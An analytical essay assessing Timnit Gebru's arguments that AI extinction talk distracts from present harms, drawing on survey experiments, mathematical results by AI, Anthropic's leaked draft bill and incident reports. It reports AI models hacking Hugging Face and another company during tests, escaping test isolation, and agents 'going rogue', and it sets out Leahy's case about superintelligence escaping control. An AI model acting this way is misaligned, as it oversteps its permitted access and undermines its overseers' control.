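The Paper also asked about that autumn's most discussed incident, in which an OpenAI model being tested had gained access to the internet and, according to press accounts, hacked Hugging Face. Gebru said that OpenAI's researchers had trained the model to exploit security flaws, and that it did so when they tested it. Their mistake, she said, was failing to isolate the test properly. She thought it was absurd to describe this as a superpowerful AI going rogue, and that doing so spared the company some of the blame because people discussed the model's power instead of the missing safeguards.

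She is persuasive about who was at fault. A laboratory that lets a virus escape can't excuse itself by saying how infectious the virus is. But people also want to know how capable the model is, and poor isolation doesn't make it any less capable. Training a model to find security flaws also doesn't determine which systems it will attack, which is what worries people like Krueger.

The interviewer then described an American news story in which a military AI system wrongly identified an ordinary merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. A naval patrol was preparing to board the ship when an officer noticed that AI had written the report on it and got it wrong. Gebru said this showed how the existential risk story is linked to real consequences, because people who believe they have a machine god will use it where lives are at stake. She held the company responsible if it had advertised the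 product misleadingly or pushed it for unsuitable uses, and the users responsible if they had acted on intelligence they hadn't checked. She said such systems should not be anywhere near military decisions without thorough verification.

This is a better argument than the one about distraction. She argues that overselling a product leads people to misuse it, which doesn't depend on attention being scarce. It also improves on the bridge comparison, which has no obvious place for the user, since drivers are rarely to blame when a bridge falls. Her account of the cause is weaker, because officers can trust a report too much without believing in a machine god, and people trusted computers too much long before anyone was selling superintelligence.

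Later in the interview she said that two countries had nearly gone to war over something a chatbot made up, which went further than her interviewer's account of the incident. She offered it as proof that "stochastic parrots" was still the right description of language models, five years after the paper. She said companies had added a lot to models like GPT-3, but the underlying mechanism was the same. The mistake shows that fluent text can be false, but not that the system understands nothing, since sailors who understand what a ship is can also misidentify one.

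When The Paper brought up researchers who had left the leading labs and were warning that models were improving themselves, Gebru said she gave no credence to anything people coming out of these companies say. She said they should publish a paper with their data and code and let other scientists check it. That is the normal scientific standard, but employees often can't meet it because the data and code belong to the company. In 2020 Gebru had called for whistleblower protection for researchers inside technology companies, but such protection is of little use if nobody listens to them until they have published.

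Gebru was just as doubtful about Amodei's proposal that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. When The Paper asked her about it, she replied that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is funded by effective altruists such as Jaan Tallinn, who also led an early investment round in Anthropic. She said that people at such organizations and at the companies share houses and friends and marry one another. She therefore didn't consider METR's assessment of rogue models a real audit, and wanted experienced cybersecurity specialists to examine the companies' practices instead. Shared funders are a good reason to want a second auditor, but they don't show that METR's assessment was wrong.

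When asked what talk of extinction draws attention away from, she listed the water and energy that data centres use, models too faulty to release, the work that companies take from writers and artists, and chatbots' effects on children. She asked whether a company whose chatbot says something dangerous to a child will argue that the chatbot, not the company, said it. She also claimed that nobody was talking about companies taking data. That is an exaggeration, since writers and artists have been suing AI companies since 2023 and newspapers have covered the cases at length.

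The Paper also asked whether AI should slow down. In 2022 she had wanted to slow the companies down, but now she distrusted the phrase "slow down" because it implies there is only one road and the only choice is how fast to drive. She blamed the term "AI" itself, which she said its inventors chose in the 1950s to avoid Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. (John McCarthy, who coined the term, later gave avoiding Wiener as one of his reasons.) She still favoured allowing enough time for testing. But when the companies that build the giant models offer to slow down, she said, she would ask whether they mean the change she hopes for.

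## How her claims compare with independent evidence and her critics' replies

Independent evidence bears on three of Gebru's claims: that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, that companies exaggerate what AI can do, and that they use fear to influence regulation. It supports the claim about regulation most and the claim about capabilities least.

### Does extinction talk distract?

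If extinction talk draws attention away from present harms, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

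The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The last column is the p-value, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call an effect real.

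| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
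| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If Gebru's claim were right, the numbers would be negative, meaning that the headlines made readers care less about present harms. Only one is negative. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment, whose figures imply that the true change was between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. So the headlines probably didn't make readers care much less about present harms.

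But the experiments tested a weaker version of her claim. The control group read nothing, so the comparison shows the effect of adding extinction stories to what people already know, whereas Gebru's complaint is that such stories replace others. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, while a Senate committee with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes said only, in the University of Zurich's press release, that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went too far in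 concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true."

Legislators' public statements are mixed evidence on whether apocalyptic fears distract policymakers from present harms. Britain's House of Lords, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though its committee would not rule out a catastrophe. This shows that the Lords shared Gebru's worry, but not that anyone had been distracted. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", which Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna mocked on their podcast as part of his "descent into doomerism" (Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*). Yet in the clip that opens Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*, Sanders talks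 about lost jobs, young people's mental health, privacy and elections before he turns to the loss of control of AI. He did call loss of control potentially "even more frightening", a ranking Gebru objects to.

The evidence on data centres fits her claims less well. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sides with Gebru and argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Two weeks later, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that opposition to data centres was so strong in both parties that President Trump said technology executives had agreed to placate it with money for local schools or steps to cut energy costs. There had been many warnings about rogue AI that month,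 but they had not made people forget the data centres being built near their homes.

Even where present harms get too little attention, extinction talk may not be the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether each supposed effect of extinction talk is happening, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. As a simpler explanation for the growth of hype and investment, the paper proposes that ChatGPT excited investors and that the rush to build more AI then made people worry about extinction.

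Two replies to Gebru's WIRED interview give reasons to doubt that concern about extinction competes with concern about present harms. Alex Turner says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, but he still ranks extinction as the bigger problem. David Krueger, who wants to halt AI development, told Democracy Now! that he wished more of his colleagues would quit over military work as Turner had. One resignation doesn't show where the public's attention goes, but it does suggest that someone who ranks extinction first can still give up a job over another concern. The journalist Kelsey Piper replied that AI able to improve itself would make present harms worse. This fits Gebru's fear that power will move to a few firms, since rivals would find it even harder to catch up with a firm whose AI builds better AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues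 for a link in the other direction, in which the harm AI already does to society can aggravate other threats to humanity's survival.

### Leahy's case that the risk is real

In calling extinction risk a distraction, Gebru assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets, so her claim also depends on how likely extinction is. Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the advocacy group ControlAI, argues for taking the risk seriously in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*.

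Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they grow a language model from data, and the result is billions of numbers that nobody really understands. Leahy cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that we understand perhaps 3% of what goes on inside. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for reaching a goal, and Leahy says this makes it ruthless about how it gets there. The leading companies say they want to build superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Anyone can copy software, so there would soon be millions of such systems, and they could design their own successors. Leahy wants governments to outlaw building one, as they would a private nuclear bomb.

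The early steps of Leahy's argument are the strongest. Developers admit that they can't fully explain their models, and models have broken out of tests. His claim that reinforcement learning makes systems "extremely sociopathic" is too sweeping, because a system's behavior also depends on what its developers reward and how they correct it. The last step rests largely on his finding it "very hard to imagine that going well," which is a reason for caution but doesn't give a probability. Still, Gebru's remark to Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist" doesn't answer him, because Leahy agrees that nobody has built superintelligence and is arguing about what happens if the companies succeed.

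### Are the capabilities hype?

In 2022 Gebru told The Markup that if language models had certain capabilities, "let's describe them," but without calling the models intelligent. That is a sensible rule, and by the end of 2026 language models had many more capabilities to describe.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős considered how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

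In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving at most three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. Under the hypothesis, there is a fixed number c above zero such that no method can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in less than about 2<sup>cn</sup> steps. The refutation shows that no such c exists. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer had checked the proof and that researchers posted simpler ones within days.

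Gebru's training-data objection doesn't apply to these results, because nobody already knew the answers. People outside OpenAI can check the proofs without having to trust the company, and checking by other scientists is the standard she set for researchers who leave the labs with warnings. The results contradict the view, which some took from "stochastic parrots", that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out.

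The proofs don't show that AI is reliable, though. In mathematics a wrong proof does little damage, because a person or program checks it before anyone uses it. In Gebru's best examples of failure, the Palestinian man's arrest and the merchant ship, people acted or nearly acted on fluent text that nobody had checked. A system that can refute a famous hypothesis may still be unfit to write a naval intelligence report. So "faulty, unreliable systems" fairly describes AI in some jobs, but it no longer describes what AI can do.

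The results also have no bearing on who is responsible when a model does damage. They may even strengthen her case about who benefits, because only OpenAI could use the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture.

They matter to the extinction debate indirectly. A system's mathematical skill isn't evidence of whether its developer can control it. But Leahy's and Krueger's arguments both depend on AI becoming very capable, and that is now easier to believe, though Krueger conceded to Democracy Now! that today's systems are still worse than people at some common-sense reasoning. People can no longer dismiss extinction on the grounds that the technology is mostly marketing, but they can still dismiss it if they expect companies or governments to keep capable systems under control.

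### Do companies use fear to shape the rules?

Gebru accuses the companies of seeking "self-policing", and after signing the White House accord in September 2026, Trump said they "understand that they have to self-police." Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, also quote him as saying, "They're going to be policing each other." The accord calls for companies to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee read both sets of reports. It says only that turning these steps into law over time "may make sense". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told them that reducing AI's harms would take "robust legal liability" and regulation, which is close to Gebru's position.

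She is right about what the companies got, but there is less evidence that they got it because of fear. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, citing growth and staying ahead of China. Amodei, not Trump, brought up "very real risks."

Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill is a better test, because the company had been circulating it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, and no other agency could suspend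 a model. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits. The draft tells the court to consider how blocking a model would hurt its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. He thinks the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim credits the draft with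 better provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft was written for a few congressional offices, put ideas the company had already published into legislative language, and left out some of what the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. Cimino also promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

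The draft supports Gebru's charge that AI companies want to escape strict oversight, but not the charge that they want to keep out rivals, since cheap audits keep nobody out. It is better evidence for her distraction claim than any survey of readers could be. A chatbot that harmed children one at a time would never reach the threshold for blocking a model, so families would have to rely on the laws the draft leaves in place.

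But AI safety advocates attacked the draft most fiercely. Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry." The shared friends and funders that Gebru complains of didn't stop them from criticizing Anthropic. Accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture also doesn't settle which rules would be better, because others who make the accusation want something quite different from Gebru. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in an interview carried by the public broadcaster TPT that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, uses the phrase "regulatory capture" about the company's gloomy predictions. Gebru wants companies to assess their products' impact before release, while Sacks advises a president who says he doesn't want to restrict them.

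Warnings from people with nothing to sell are the main problem for her claim. Krueger, who works at a university and runs a nonprofit, has a cause to promote but no AI product. He wants governments to stop the production of advanced AI chips and take some existing ones offline, which would ruin the companies' plans. He says he began to worry when he entered the field in 2012 or 2013, when talk of superhuman AI would get you "laughed out of the room." Yoshua Bengio, whose change of mind had puzzled Gebru, advised people at the leading companies in October 2026, according to a headline in Hashim's publication: "If you prioritize safety, leave." Gebru may be right that companies exploit a fear other people sincerely hold, but that doesn't explain where the fear came from or show that it is mistaken.

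Leahy accuses the companies of the opposite kind of marketing. When Democracy Now! asked him about Anthropic raising its rating for misalignment risk (roughly, the risk that its models act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low," he said such ratings mostly serve to reassure the public. A company that wanted to frighten people would be unlikely to choose "low." Both accusations could be true, since the companies could be promoting their models' power to investors while reassuring customers about the danger.

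The same question applies to OpenAI's own reports of misbehaviour. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If Gebru's argument about responsibility is right, a report that an agent "went rogue" helps the company because readers blame the agent. Yet critics have used these reports against the industry. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cited the hacking incidents to Rugaber and colleagues to explain his scepticism of self-policing.

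An incident report can excuse a company or expose it, depending largely on what the report includes. When Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, it said that Irregular, the firm running the test, had accidentally given the model internet access. From that, the public can learn which people made a mistake. A report that describes only what the model did leaves this out, and as long as reporting is voluntary, the company decides which kind to publish. Anthropic's draft would override state law on incident reporting, among other subjects.
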